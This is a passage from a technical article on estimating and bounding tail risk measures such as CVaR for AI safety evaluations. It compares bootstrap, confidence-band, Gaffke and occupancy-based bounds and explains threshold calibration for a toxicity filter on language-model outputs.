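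A test on the mean could easily miss the error in the printed sum. For expected loss, the printed sum gives 0.0825, and the correct value for this sample is 0.0805. The values are close because the printed sum is approximately right when losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the sample's variance happens to be close to that of such a spread. Safety scores are rarely spread so evenly. If nine tenths of outputs have zero loss and the worst tenth are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gaps between losses in the tail are ten times as wide as they would be if all the losses were spread evenly. In a large sample, the printed sum would then make the standard error of CVaR at 0.9 ten times too small.

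The mistake doesn't invalidate the theorem, and it doesn't show that the paper's experiments are wrong. Chen and colleagues also give a separate formula for CVaR:

σ² = variance of max(xᵢ, VaR) / (1 − β)²

This is the h method apart from a constant, and it gives the correct 0.60 for the sample (or 0.67 if the variance is computed with n − 1). Chen and colleagues later published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, and readers can apply the doubling test to the formula in that version before using it.

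### Why concave measures come out too low

The sample mean has no bias, but the estimate of any other concave distortion risk measure is generally too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality: if g is concave, the average of g over a random quantity is at most g of the quantity's average. At every x, the share of the sample with a loss above x is correct on average, so

E[g(1 − F_n(x))] ≤ g(E[1 − F_n(x)]) = g(1 − F(x))

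Integrating over x shows that the expected estimate is at most the true measure. Kim (2010), in *Bias correction for estimated distortion risk measure using the bootstrap*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. For CVaR, the result also follows from Gribkova and colleagues' formula, because the remainder they subtract is never negative.

To see the size of the bias, suppose the ten losses are the whole distribution and an evaluator repeatedly draws samples of ten from it with replacement. The average estimate of CVaR at 0.8 is then 0.67, below the true value of 0.75. About a third of the samples don't include the loss of 0.9, and the samples that include it several times don't fully make up for this. The average estimate is also too low for √u (0.415 instead of 0.448) and for the dual-power measure (0.382 instead of 0.397).

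The dual-power bias shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/n, so with 1,000 outputs it is about 0.00015. But bias can remain large when g is steep and the harm is rare. If 1 per cent of outputs fail a pass-or-fail test, the √u measure is 0.1. With samples of 100 outputs, the average estimate is 0.077, and 37 per cent of samples contain no failures and give an estimate of zero.

This bias is a problem for safety evaluation because a small test makes a model look safer than it is. It can also distort comparisons. If two identical models are tested, one on 100 outputs and the other on 10,000, the one tested on 100 will tend to have the lower estimated CVaR.

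### How many scores the tail contains

A test of 1,000 outputs sounds large, but an estimate of CVaR at 0.99 is the average of only ten of them. Troop and Godin (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, give this shortage of data above VaR as the reason why the sample average works poorly at extreme levels. The number of observations in the tail is n(1 − β):

| Scored outputs | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
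|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |

The variance formula for CVaR can be rearranged to show the effect of this number directly. If s is the standard deviation of the losses in the tail and m is the distance from VaR to CVaR,

(standard error)² = (s² + β × m²) / (n(1 − β))

The number of tail observations takes the place of the sample size. The m² term arises because the number of outputs above the true VaR varies from sample to sample, even if all the tail losses are equal. In the ten-loss sample, s is 0.15 and m is 0.35, so most of CVaR's variance comes from the m² term.

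An evaluator can use the formula to plan a test. Suppose s and m are both 0.2 and the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.05. The test then needs about 30 tail observations, which means about 300 scored outputs for CVaR at 0.9 and about 3,200 at 0.99. Both s and m are unknown before the test, so the evaluator needs a pilot sample or a pessimistic guess.

When human scores are expensive, scores from an automatic judge can supplement them. *QuEst* (2025) combines three L-statistics: one from n human-scored outputs, one from automatic scores on the same outputs, and one from automatic scores on N further outputs. The difference between the two automatic estimates corrects the human estimate if the human-scored sample happens to be unusually mild or severe. The combined estimate is asymptotically normal. With the best choice of correction, its variance is lower than that of the human-only estimate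 by a fraction r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between the h values of the human and automatic scores. With r = 0.8 and ten times as many automatic scores as human ones, the standard error falls by about 35 per cent. For CVaR, the gain depends on how well the human and automatic scores agree in the tail, because the h values of all milder outputs are zero.

### Ties, unbounded weights and heavy tails

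Judges often use a few fixed scores, so real losses have ties and violate the continuity condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem. Their convention that every refusal has zero loss creates a tie at zero by itself. Ties alone do little damage to CVaR. If 30 per cent of outputs have zero loss, they all fall well below the cut-off and have the same h value.

The problem comes from a gap in the scores exactly at level β. Gribkova and colleagues explain that normality requires the quantile function to be continuous at β, while consistency does not. The ten-loss distribution fails this condition at β = 0.8, where its quantile function jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. The sample cut-off then keeps switching between 0.4 and 0.6, however large the sample. The error in CVaR behaves like the smaller of two normal variables, one for each cut-off, so the estimate is biased downwards, and the bias stays at about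 a quarter of the standard error as the sample grows. The standard error formula gives 0.25 with a cut-off of 0.4 and 0.14 with a cut-off of 0.6.

The problem is worse for VaR, because its estimate does not converge: in large samples it is 0.4 about half the time and 0.6 the other half. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a level that is not close to a jump in the quantile function. For the ten losses, the function is flat at 0.75, where CVaR is 0.68 with a standard error of 0.20. The evaluator should check for nearby jumps on a pilot sample, not on the final scores.

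The weights of the √u measure and the Wang transform grow without limit as p approaches 1, so the theorem for bounded weights covers neither. Mason (1981), in *Asymptotic Normality of Linear Combinations of Order Statistics*, extended Stigler's result to a wide class of weight functions. Helmers and Huskova, in *Berry-Esseen bounds for L-statistics with unbounded weight functions*, bounded the error of the normal approximation for weights that grow logarithmically, but the √u and Wang weights grow faster.

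In some cases the restriction comes from the method of proof. *Closed-form estimation of the exponential scale under two-sided informative random censorship* (2026) studies a statistic with the weight function u^(−λ), which is infinite at zero. Writing the statistic in terms of F instead of the quantiles removes the unbounded weight, and the approximation by an ordinary average then holds for every λ between 0 and 1. This result covers only one statistic and may not hold for other weights. For losses between 0 and 1, σ² for the √u measure is finite (at most one quarter), but the normal approximation can still be poor when a test contains few or no failures, as the pass-or-fail example shows.

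If the severity scale has no upper limit, as when the loss is a sum of money or a number of people harmed, the variance itself may be infinite. Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−a) for large x. The table shows how large a must be:

| Measure | Finite value | Finite σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss and CVaR | a > 1 | a > 2 |
| Proportional hazard, exponent 0.81 | a > 1.23 | a > 3.23 |
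| √u | a > 2 | never |

When a is between 1 and 2, the CVaR estimate still converges, but more slowly than 1/√n, and its scaled error does not approach a normal distribution. The evaluator can't detect this from the sample variance, which is always finite. The √u measure has this problem however large a is. A measure with a steep distortion function is therefore hardest to estimate for heavy-tailed harms, even though those harms are the reason to use it.

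El Methni and Stupfler (2018), in *Improved estimators of extreme Wang distortion risk measures for very heavy-tailed distributions*, remove or cap the largest observations and then correct for the lost information. Their corrected estimators appear to do better overall than the standard ones in difficult small samples with very heavy tails.

### What the bootstrap can and cannot repair

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population. It draws n losses from the sample with replacement, recalculates the estimate and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the results approximates the standard error, and their average minus the original estimate approximates the bias.

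For ten losses, one can calculate the result exactly, without simulation, in the same way as the bias above. The resampled CVaR at 0.8 averages 0.67, which is 0.08 below the original estimate. Adding 0.08 to that estimate gives a corrected value of 0.83. The standard deviation of the resampled values is 0.19, compared with 0.25 from the variance formula. The two differ because the formula fixes the cut-off at 0.4, while in some resamples it is 0.6.

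Kim uses this exact form of the bootstrap to prove that the bias is negative for concave g. Resampling makes the sorted losses less spread out on average, so the largest loss in a resample averages 0.77 instead of 0.9. Correcting for the bias can add more variance than it removes in bias, because the estimated bias is uncertain. Kim therefore proposes a guideline for choosing between the corrected and uncorrected estimates by their mean squared error.

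The correction matters most in small samples with heavy tails. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) found that standard estimators tended to underestimate expected shortfall in this setting, and that a bootstrap correction performed significantly better. The adjustments were also much larger for expected shortfall than for VaR at the same level.

In *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Methods for Risk Measures and Related Quantities*, Peng, Qi and colleagues obtained better confidence intervals in simulations than the normal approximation or a naive bootstrap gave. Their method leaves out one observation at a time and then finds which values of the risk measure are compatible with the results.

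The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of a gap at level β, because its answer depends on which side of the gap the sample falls. It is also unreliable when the variance is infinite. And no resample can contain a loss larger than the largest one in the sample. The corrected estimate of 0.83 allows for the chance that a sample misses a known loss of 0.9, but not for the possibility that the model sometimes produces a loss of 1. If all 100 scored outputs have zero loss, every resample is all zeros too, so the estimate, its standard error and the bootstrap correction are all zero, even if the model fails on 1% of outputs.

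## Upper confidence bounds on a tail measure

To decide whether a model is safe enough, an evaluator needs a number that the true risk probably doesn't exceed. An upper confidence bound is a number R⁺, computed from the n scored losses, with the property that

P(true risk ≤ R⁺) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to repeated samples. With δ = 0.05, an evaluator who repeated the whole test many times would get a bound at or above the true risk at least 95 per cent of the time.

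An upper bound on CVaR that holds for every distribution also needs a largest possible loss, taken here to be 1. Without one, the sample could miss a rare harm of any size, so the only valid bound would be infinite.

To compare the methods, suppose a test has 1,000 independent losses, of which 900 are zero and the other 100 are evenly spaced from 0.005 to 0.5. The estimate of CVaR at level 0.95 is the mean of the worst 50 losses, which is 0.378.

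### A band around the whole distribution

Quantile Risk Control, the framework that Snell and colleagues proposed in 2022, bounds the distribution first and the risk measure second:

1. From the losses, construct a function G that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no higher than the true distribution function F at any x.
2. If G is never above F, it reaches each share p at the same loss as F or at a larger one. Every quantile of G is therefore at least as large as the matching quantile of F.
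3. Since the weights of a distortion risk measure are never negative, the measure calculated from G is at least as large as the true one.

The simplest choice of G comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It states that the sample's distribution function F_n differs from F by ε or more somewhere with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

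With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.043, and G is F_n lowered by that amount. At the largest observed loss, F_n is 1 and G is 0.957. The remaining 0.043 of probability could lie at any larger losses, so a safe bound has to place it all at the largest possible loss.

CVaR at 0.95 averages only the worst 5 per cent of outputs, so a 4.3 per cent share with a loss of 1 makes up about 86 per cent of its weight (0.043 divided by 0.05). In the example, the bound is 0.93, although no observed loss is above 0.5. It would be 0.86 even if all 1,000 losses were zero.

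This version of the inequality, which Chen and colleagues use, limits errors in both directions. An upper bound on risk only has to allow for F_n being too high, so Snell and colleagues replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). This reduces ε to 0.039, the weight on the largest loss to 77 per cent and the bound in the example to 0.88.

More data tightens the bound slowly, because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The evaluator would need about 60,000 losses to reduce the weight on the largest loss to 10 per cent. With fewer than 600 losses, the one-sided bound on CVaR at 0.95 is 1, whatever their values.

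### Why Berk–Jones is tighter in the tail

The DKW band lowers F_n by the same amount everywhere, but F_n is much more accurate near the ends of the distribution than in the middle. If F is continuous, its value at the i-th smallest of n losses has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. For n = 1,000, its standard deviation is about 0.016 at the middle loss, 0.007 at the 950th and 0.001 at the largest. Lowering F_n by 0.043 is far more than necessary for the largest losses.

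The Berk–Jones band sets a lower limit on F at each observed loss. Each limit is percentile s of the relevant beta distribution, where s is the largest value for which all n limits hold together with probability 1 − δ. These limits depend only on n and δ, so they are the same for every model. They remain valid with tied scores, because ties can only make F higher at an observed loss.

The exact value of s has to be computed numerically, but the limit at the largest loss is easy to bracket. F at the largest of n losses is below u with probability uⁿ, so the limit there is s^(1/n). The value of s is at most δ, because otherwise this one limit would fail too often. It is at least δ/n, because if each of n limits fails with probability δ/n, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ (the Bonferroni correction). With 1,000 losses, the probability left for the largest possible loss is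 therefore between 0.003 and 0.0099, which is between 6 and 20 per cent of the weight in CVaR at 0.95.

In the example, using δ/n for every limit gives a bound of 0.56, and the exact Berk–Jones bound is lower. The method achieves its accuracy in the tail by using wider limits in the middle of the distribution, which don't affect CVaR.

Snell and colleagues also propose a truncated version that drops the limits at the lower losses, so the whole allowance for error goes to quantiles at or above the level the evaluator cares about.

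Their tests on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model must recognise the objects, show how much the choice of band matters. They used 500 calibration losses, δ = 0.05 and CVaR at 0.9, and chose among 500 settings of the model:

| Band | Average bound | Average CVaR on other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

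The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band has the same width everywhere, like the DKW band, and its poor result is easy to reproduce. Snell and colleagues divided δ by 500 so that the bounds would hold for all 500 settings at once. A one-sided DKW band at δ = 0.0001 has a width of 0.096, so 96 per cent of the weight in CVaR at 0.9 falls on a loss of 1. The truncated Berk–Jones bound is much tighter but still twice the CVaR on the other photographs.

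The February 2025 preprint by Chen and colleagues defines the Berk–Jones statistic as a maximum over the n losses. Anyone programming the band from that preprint should use a minimum instead, as Snell and colleagues do, because every limit has to hold, not just one.

### The price of covering every weighting

A single confidence band bounds all distortion risk measures at once. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes the bound on any one measure conservative, since that bound can still hold when the band fails at some loss.

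Snell and colleagues' results support this. They fixed the model's setting in advance, used δ = 0.05 and ran 1,000 trials on each of two datasets. The three Berk–Jones bands rose above the distribution function at some point in 2.0 to 4.3 per cent of trials, but the bounds from these bands on the average quantile between levels 0.6 and 0.9 failed in at most 0.5 per cent.

If the evaluator knows the measure in advance, a method designed for that measure usually gives a tighter bound. For expected loss on MS-COCO, a method designed for means gave a bound of 0.055, compared with 0.088 from Berk–Jones and an actual value of 0.048. For VaR at 0.9, a bound based on one well-chosen loss from the sorted sample was 0.166, compared with 0.179 from Berk–Jones.

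The band is worth using despite its drawback when the measure may change after the test. Snell and colleagues give the example of an external auditor who changes the reporting requirements. With a full band, the auditor can look at the scores, try several levels of CVaR and report any of them without invalidating the guarantee. With the truncated band, the auditor can do this only for measures that ignore quantiles below the band's starting level.

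A developer who tunes a model for one measure may still get a weak bound on another. On Go Emotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, Snell and colleagues obtained an average CVaR bound of 0.570 when they chose the model's setting by CVaR, but 0.700 when they chose it by expected loss. Each bound is valid for its own setting.

### The normal bound

The second method starts from the L-statistic and adds a multiple of its standard error:

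R⁺ = estimate + z × standard error

Here z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. In the example, the standard error is 0.020 and the bound is 0.41, far below either band.

The normal bound is tighter because it concerns only the measure the evaluator chose. Its coverage approaches 1 − δ as n grows, but that coverage is not guaranteed for any particular n. The bound also does not depend on the largest possible loss, so it is zero if every score is zero.

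In small samples, several errors tend to make the upper bound too low. The estimate of a concave measure is too low on average, and a sample that misses the worst outputs usually gives both a low estimate and a low standard error. An evaluator who tries several levels and reports the most favourable one reduces coverage further.

### Counting where future losses fall

Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to combine the tightness of the normal bound with a guarantee for small samples. It starts from a different problem, predicting how bad the next m outputs will be.

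The n calibration losses divide the scale from 0 to 1 into n + 1 bins, and each of the m future losses will fall into one of them. If all n + m losses are drawn independently from the same distribution, every way of interleaving the two groups in sorted order is equally likely. Every possible list of bin counts is therefore equally likely, whatever that distribution is.

Suppose there are two calibration losses, 0.1 and 0.4, and two future ones. Six lists of counts are possible, each with probability one sixth. The method treats each future loss as if it were at the top of its bin:

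| Future losses in the lowest, middle and highest bin | Losses at the top of their bins | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 and 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The CVaR of two losses at level 0.5 is the larger loss. It is 0.4 or less in three of the six lists, so 0.4 is an upper bound with 50 per cent confidence. This confidence level is correct because the largest of four independent losses is equally likely to be a calibration loss or a future one. Higher confidence requires a bound of 1.

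With hundreds of losses there are too many lists to go through, so Shi and colleagues draw lists at random and take the 1 − δ quantile of the results. With 95 per cent confidence, 100,000 draws give simulated probabilities within half a percentage point of the exact ones.

### A gap in the proof

The counts are equally likely only before anyone sees the calibration losses. If both calibration losses are unusually low, most future losses will fall in the highest bin. The published proof treats the counts as equally likely even after the calibration losses are known.

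This does not matter for the worst of two losses, because the same three lists always give the lowest results. The order can change for the mean. If the larger calibration loss were 0.7 instead of 0.4, two losses in the middle bin would have a mean of 0.70 and one loss in each outer bin would have a mean of 0.55, so the third and fourth rows would swap. The set of lists below the bound then depends on the calibration losses, and its probability no longer follows from the uniform counts alone. CVaR usually has the same problem, because it averages several losses.

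The bound may still hold despite the gap in the proof. For expected loss and an unlimited number of future outputs, the method reduces to a bound based on a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed, whose validity was for some time only conjectured. According to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026), Vlassis and Thomas have proved that this bound has the stated coverage for every sample size. Their proof is for the mean, so it doesn't settle whether the bound holds for CVaR.

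A second, more serious problem is that Shi and colleagues state their theorem for the true risk of the model, but their argument concerns the risk measured on the m future outputs. The two can be very different when m is small. Suppose a model has loss 1 on 5 per cent of outputs and zero loss on the rest, so that its CVaR at 0.9 is 0.5. A single future output has zero loss with probability 0.95. With m = 1 and 1,000 calibration losses, the method will almost always give a 90 per cent bound of zero, which is valid for the next output but too low for the model's true risk.

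To bound the true risk, the evaluator should let m go to infinity, which turns the bin counts into random shares that add up to 1. In the example, this gives a bound of about 0.43. The appendix formula for this version places each share at the bottom of its bin, so a test with only zero losses would get a bound of zero. The formula should use the top of each bin, as the main text does.

Shi and colleagues also offer a weaker guarantee, without δ, that the risk on future outputs stays below the target on average. With one future output and expected loss as the measure, it reduces to an existing method, conformal risk control, which adds one loss of 1 to the sample and takes the mean. For the earlier sample of ten losses, this gives 3.5/11, or 0.32. In their experiments with a target CVaR of 0.4, the average on test data was between 0.379 and 0.387. With an average this close to the target,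 many individual calibrations could exceed it.

### A proven bound for CVaR alone

The theorem about means can also produce a bound on CVaR. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) uses a standard definition of CVaR as a minimum, which in the present notation is

CVaR at level β = the smallest value, over all c, of c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − β)

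For any fixed c, the expression on the right is therefore at least as large as CVaR. Its only unknown is the mean of a variable between 0 and 1 − c. An evaluator can choose c before the test, bound that mean with Gaffke's method, and substitute the result.

Gaffke's bound is simple to simulate. Each draw generates n + 1 random weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. It multiplies the n observed values by n of the weights and the largest possible value by the last one, then adds the products. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of this total over many draws. With pass-or-fail losses, it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, the usual exact limit on a failure rate. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) reports that in large samples the interval is as narrow as the one based on the normal distribution.

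In the example, c = 0.25 gives a CVaR bound of about 0.44, which is only slightly above the normal bound and is valid for any number of independent losses. The best c is the true VaR, which the evaluator doesn't know, but a pilot sample can supply a reasonable guess. A poor guess loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, and small errors have little effect. With c = 0.3, the expression evaluated on the sample rises only from 0.378 to 0.382. However, the guarantee would no longer hold if the evaluator chose c from the final scores.

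### The 2026 comparison

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on finding tumours in images of the gut, recognising objects in MS-COCO photographs and labelling emotions in Reddit comments. The loss was the share of the correct answer that the model missed, such as the proportion of tumour pixels left unmarked. Adjusting a model's threshold to include more pixels or labels lowered the loss but made the output less informative.

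In each of 1,000 repetitions, every method used 200 calibration losses to find the most informative setting for which its bound on CVaR at 0.8 was no more than 0.4. The nominal coverage was 0.90. Shi and colleagues then calculated the CVaR of 500 test losses and counted how often it was at or below 0.4:

| Task | Normal bound | Truncated Berk–Jones | Occupancy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
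| Objects | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Emotions | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

The Berk–Jones bound never failed, but it was extremely conservative. With a target of 0.4, the average CVaR on the test losses was only between 0.06 and 0.08. The model therefore had to include about twice as many labels as under the occupancy method, with 6.8 objects per photograph instead of 3.3 and 11.1 emotions per comment instead of 5.4.

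The occupancy method's coverage was also above 90 per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which takes a limited set of values and so violates the smoothness condition in their theorem about tightness. On artificial data with smooth losses, coverage approached 90 per cent as the calibration set grew.

They conclude that the normal bound is invalid at this sample size. But the test was not quite fair, because the bound is meant to exceed the model's true CVaR, and the table reports how often it exceeded the CVaR of 500 test losses, which has its own sampling error.

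The effect of this mismatch is easy to calculate. If σ/√n is the standard error of the estimate, its variance is σ²/200 for the calibration losses and σ²/500 for the test losses. The difference between the two estimates has the sum of these variances, which is 1.4 times σ²/200. The normal bound adds 1.28 standard errors for 90 per cent confidence, so even if the normal approximation were perfect, the expected coverage on the test losses would be

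Φ(1.28 / √1.4) ≈ 0.86

About four of the six missing percentage points therefore come from how the experiment scored coverage. The remaining shortfall is between 1.7 and 2.0 points. With 1,000 repetitions, chance alone produces errors of about 1.1 points in each result, so no single task shows a clear failure. But all three tasks fall short by a similar amount, which is harder to attribute to chance.

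A small real shortfall would not be surprising, because the worst fifth of 200 losses contains only 40 values and the losses have many ties. Judging from the three results, the normal bound probably exceeded the true CVaR in about 87 or 88 per cent of repetitions. A normal bound on the risk of m future outputs requires multiplying the margin by √(1 + n/m), which is √1.4 here.

The appendix to the comparison also repeats the incorrect variance sum from the preprint by Chen and colleagues. For CVaR at 0.8 with 200 losses, that sum would add a margin of about 0.022 regardless of the scores. If the worst fifth of losses started at 0.2 and had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this margin would give coverage of only about 0.67 on the test losses. The reported coverage is much higher, which suggests that the experiments used a correct formula.

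### Choosing a bound

The choice depends mainly on whether the measure is fixed before the test and how many losses lie in the tail. The second column gives the 95 per cent bound on CVaR at 0.95 for the example with 1,000 losses, where the estimate was 0.378.

| Method | Bound | Guarantee | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided DKW band | 0.88 | All distortion measures, any n | A quick check with tens of thousands of losses |
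| Berk–Jones band | Below 0.56 | All distortion measures, any n | A measure that may change after the test |
| Gaffke's bound with a fixed c | 0.44 | CVaR, any n | CVaR at a level fixed in advance |
| Occupancy method, unlimited m | 0.43 | Not yet proved for CVaR | A second opinion on the true risk |
| Normal bound | 0.41 | The chosen measure, as n grows | Several hundred losses in the tail |

For a safety decision based on a few hundred or a few thousand outputs, Gaffke's bound with a fixed c is the best default. It has only minor disadvantages compared with the normal bound, and its guarantee holds at any sample size. If an auditor or regulator might later ask about another level or distortion function, the evaluator should also report a Berk–Jones band.

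The normal bound is reasonable when the tail has several hundred losses and the quantile function has no jump near the chosen level. Chen and colleagues calibrated a toxicity filter on about 6,000 prompts, which left 600 in the tail at level 0.9, and the risk on new prompts stayed within the target. The normal bound is also the easiest to extend to other smooth weightings, such as the dual-power transform. For these weightings, the fixed-c method would need a separate cut-off for each CVaR in the mixture.

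With a finite m, the occupancy method suits an evaluator who must make a promise about a batch of known size, such as the next 500 summaries a hospital will receive. The proof of its coverage of CVaR is incomplete, so the evidence for that coverage comes from experiments.

None of these methods makes up for having very few outputs in the tail. In that case, the evaluator will learn more by lowering the level or scoring more outputs than by switching to another bound.

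## Using a bound to decide which outputs to release

If the upper bound on a model's risk is above the target α, the developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or release fewer of its outputs. Releasing fewer outputs is usually easiest, because it needs only a filter with one adjustable setting. Chen and colleagues developed a way to choose that setting so that a distortion risk measure stays at or below α.

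### From two scores to one threshold

The developer wants to limit harm as people would rate it, but nobody can collect human ratings while a chatbot is answering users. A machine score, such as the output of a toxicity classifier, is available at once. The filter therefore releases a response only if its machine score is below a threshold λ, and the developer uses human ratings collected beforehand to set λ:

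1. Draw n prompts from the population that the model will serve, and sample a set of candidate responses to each.
2. Have people rate every candidate, and compute its machine score.
3. For a given λ, keep the candidates with machine scores below λ and record the worst human rating among them as the loss for that prompt. If no candidate is left, the model declines to answer and the loss is zero.
4. From the n losses, calculate an upper confidence bound on the chosen risk measure.
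5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on a grid of thresholds, starting with the lowest, and stop at the first bound above α. The last threshold before that is the one to use.

Here are four candidate responses to one prompt, in order of machine score:

| Machine score | Human rating | Worst rating once the filter admits this response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

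The last column never falls, even though the machine score ranks the second and third responses in the wrong order. Raising the threshold can add responses to the set but can't remove any, so the worst rating in the set can't fall. This is true for every prompt, so no distortion risk measure of the losses can fall either.

Recording the worst rating lets the developer release any response in the set, such as the one with the lowest machine score or the most informative one, because no response's loss can exceed the recorded loss.

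### Why the search needs no correction

Testing many settings usually weakens a guarantee. If each of a hundred bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be much higher, and a developer who looks for the most permissive setting will tend to pick one whose bound has failed. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of settings, as Snell and colleagues did for their 500 settings. With a hundred thresholds, this would double the margin that the normal bound adds to the estimate, from 1.645 to 3.29 standard errors.

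Monotonicity makes the correction unnecessary, because only one bound has to hold however many thresholds there are. Since the true risk never falls as λ rises, every threshold up to some point is safe and every threshold beyond it is unsafe. Let λ* be the lowest unsafe threshold on the grid, which depends on the model and the population of prompts but not on the calibration sample. The search can end at an unsafe threshold only if it accepts λ*, which requires the bound at λ* to be no higher than α. The true risk at λ* is above α, so the bound would have to be wrong, and the probability of that is at most δ.

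This argument depends on the stopping rule. Suppose α is 0.25 and the bounds at six successive thresholds are 0.08, 0.15, 0.23, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.41. (A bound can dip because the standard error can fall even when the estimated risk doesn't.) The procedure stops at the fourth threshold, where the bound exceeds α, and chooses the third. If it could also accept the fifth, every unsafe threshold would have its own chance to pass by luck.

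On a fixed grid, the stopping rule would protect the guarantee even if the risk were not monotone in λ. Because the risk is monotone, no threshold beyond λ* is safe, so the developer loses little by stopping.

Raters can also save labour by starting with the responses that have the lowest machine scores and stopping when a bound exceeds α, since rating the remaining responses wouldn't change the result.

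### When the machine score is poor

Chen and colleagues' theorem holds even if the machine score disagrees with human judgement. Human ratings supply the losses, and the machine score only determines the order in which responses enter the set. If harmful responses enter early, the bounds reach α at a low threshold and few responses pass. The scoring model must be trained on data other than the calibration set. A developer who tries several scoring models on the calibration set and keeps the most convenient one must correct for that selection or use a new calibration set.

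The price of a poor score is repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest generating responses to a new prompt until one passes. If a share s of the responses to that prompt would pass, this takes 1/s samples on average, so

expected cost = average over prompts of 1/s

A few difficult prompts can account for most of this average. If half of the responses pass on 90 per cent of prompts, but only 2 per cent pass on the rest, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 samples per prompt.

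To see how much the quality of the score matters, suppose one response in ten is toxic, at random across prompts. Toxic responses have a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0. The target is a CVaR of 0.25 at level 0.9, and each prompt has 40 candidates. Ignoring sampling error, this target allows a toxic response to pass in at most 2.5 per cent of candidate sets.

- A perfect machine score lets all the harmless responses pass, so the system needs about 1.1 samples per prompt.
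- A machine score that is pure noise lets toxic and harmless responses pass at the same rate. That rate can be only about 0.63 per cent, so the system needs about 158 samples.

But in the second case, sampling until a response passes breaks the guarantee. During calibration, about 78 per cent of prompts have no passing response among their 40 candidates, and the procedure records these as refusals with zero loss. A system that keeps sampling will also answer those prompts. Because the filter is pure noise, one in ten of the system's answers is toxic, the same rate as without a filter. Its CVaR is therefore 1 instead of 0.25.

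The developer can restore the guarantee by stopping after the same number of candidates as in calibration and declining to answer if none has passed. In the example, the CVaR is then about 0.22. The theorem covers this version because the response always comes from a set like those used in calibration. With a good machine score, the limit makes little difference, because almost every prompt has a passing candidate. The developer must also keep any other filter applied to the calibration responses, such as a quality check.

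Recording the loss of the worst candidate can overstate the risk to a user who receives only one response. If 1 per cent of a model's responses are toxic and each prompt has 32 independent candidates, about 28 per cent of the unfiltered sets contain a toxic response, but a user who receives one response has a 1 per cent chance of getting a toxic one. A developer who will always release the first passing candidate could record the loss of that response instead. This loss can fall as λ rises, but on a fixed grid the stopping rule still preserves the guarantee.

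### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to study how often language models produce toxic continuations. LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, generated 40 responses to each prompt. The researchers removed low-quality and near-duplicate responses and kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 60 per cent of the prompts to choose the threshold and the rest to test it.

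The experiment used no human judgements, though rating every candidate for 6,000 calibration prompts could have taken up to 192,000. Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, supplied the "human" scores. The machine scores came from three worse versions of Detoxify, which the researchers made by retraining it on skewed samples of online comments. Their rank correlations with the "human" scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

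The experiment controlled CVaR and VaR at levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with δ = 0.05 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35. It compared the normal bound based on the L-statistic with bounds from the DKW and Berk–Jones bands:

- On average, all three methods kept the risk on the test prompts within the target.
- The L-statistic bound was the least conservative and needed the fewest samples per released response. Its advantage grew with the level.
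- Sampling became cheaper as the correlation between the two scores rose.

The growing advantage is expected given the width of the bands. With 6,000 prompts, the DKW band puts 3.5 per cent of the CVaR weight on the largest possible loss at level 0.5 and 17.5 per cent at level 0.9. For the L-statistic bound, the gap between the target and the CVaR on the test prompts was about the same at all three levels.

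The experiment is better evidence about cost than about the guarantee. A guarantee at 95 per cent confidence allows the risk to exceed the target in one calibration out of twenty. Chen and colleagues repeated the test 15 times for the L-statistic and DKW methods, but only three times for Berk–Jones because it was slow. If a method failed in 10 per cent of calibrations, 15 independent repetitions would still show no failures about a fifth of the time. The actual repetitions also reused the same 10,000 prompts, so they were not fully independent.

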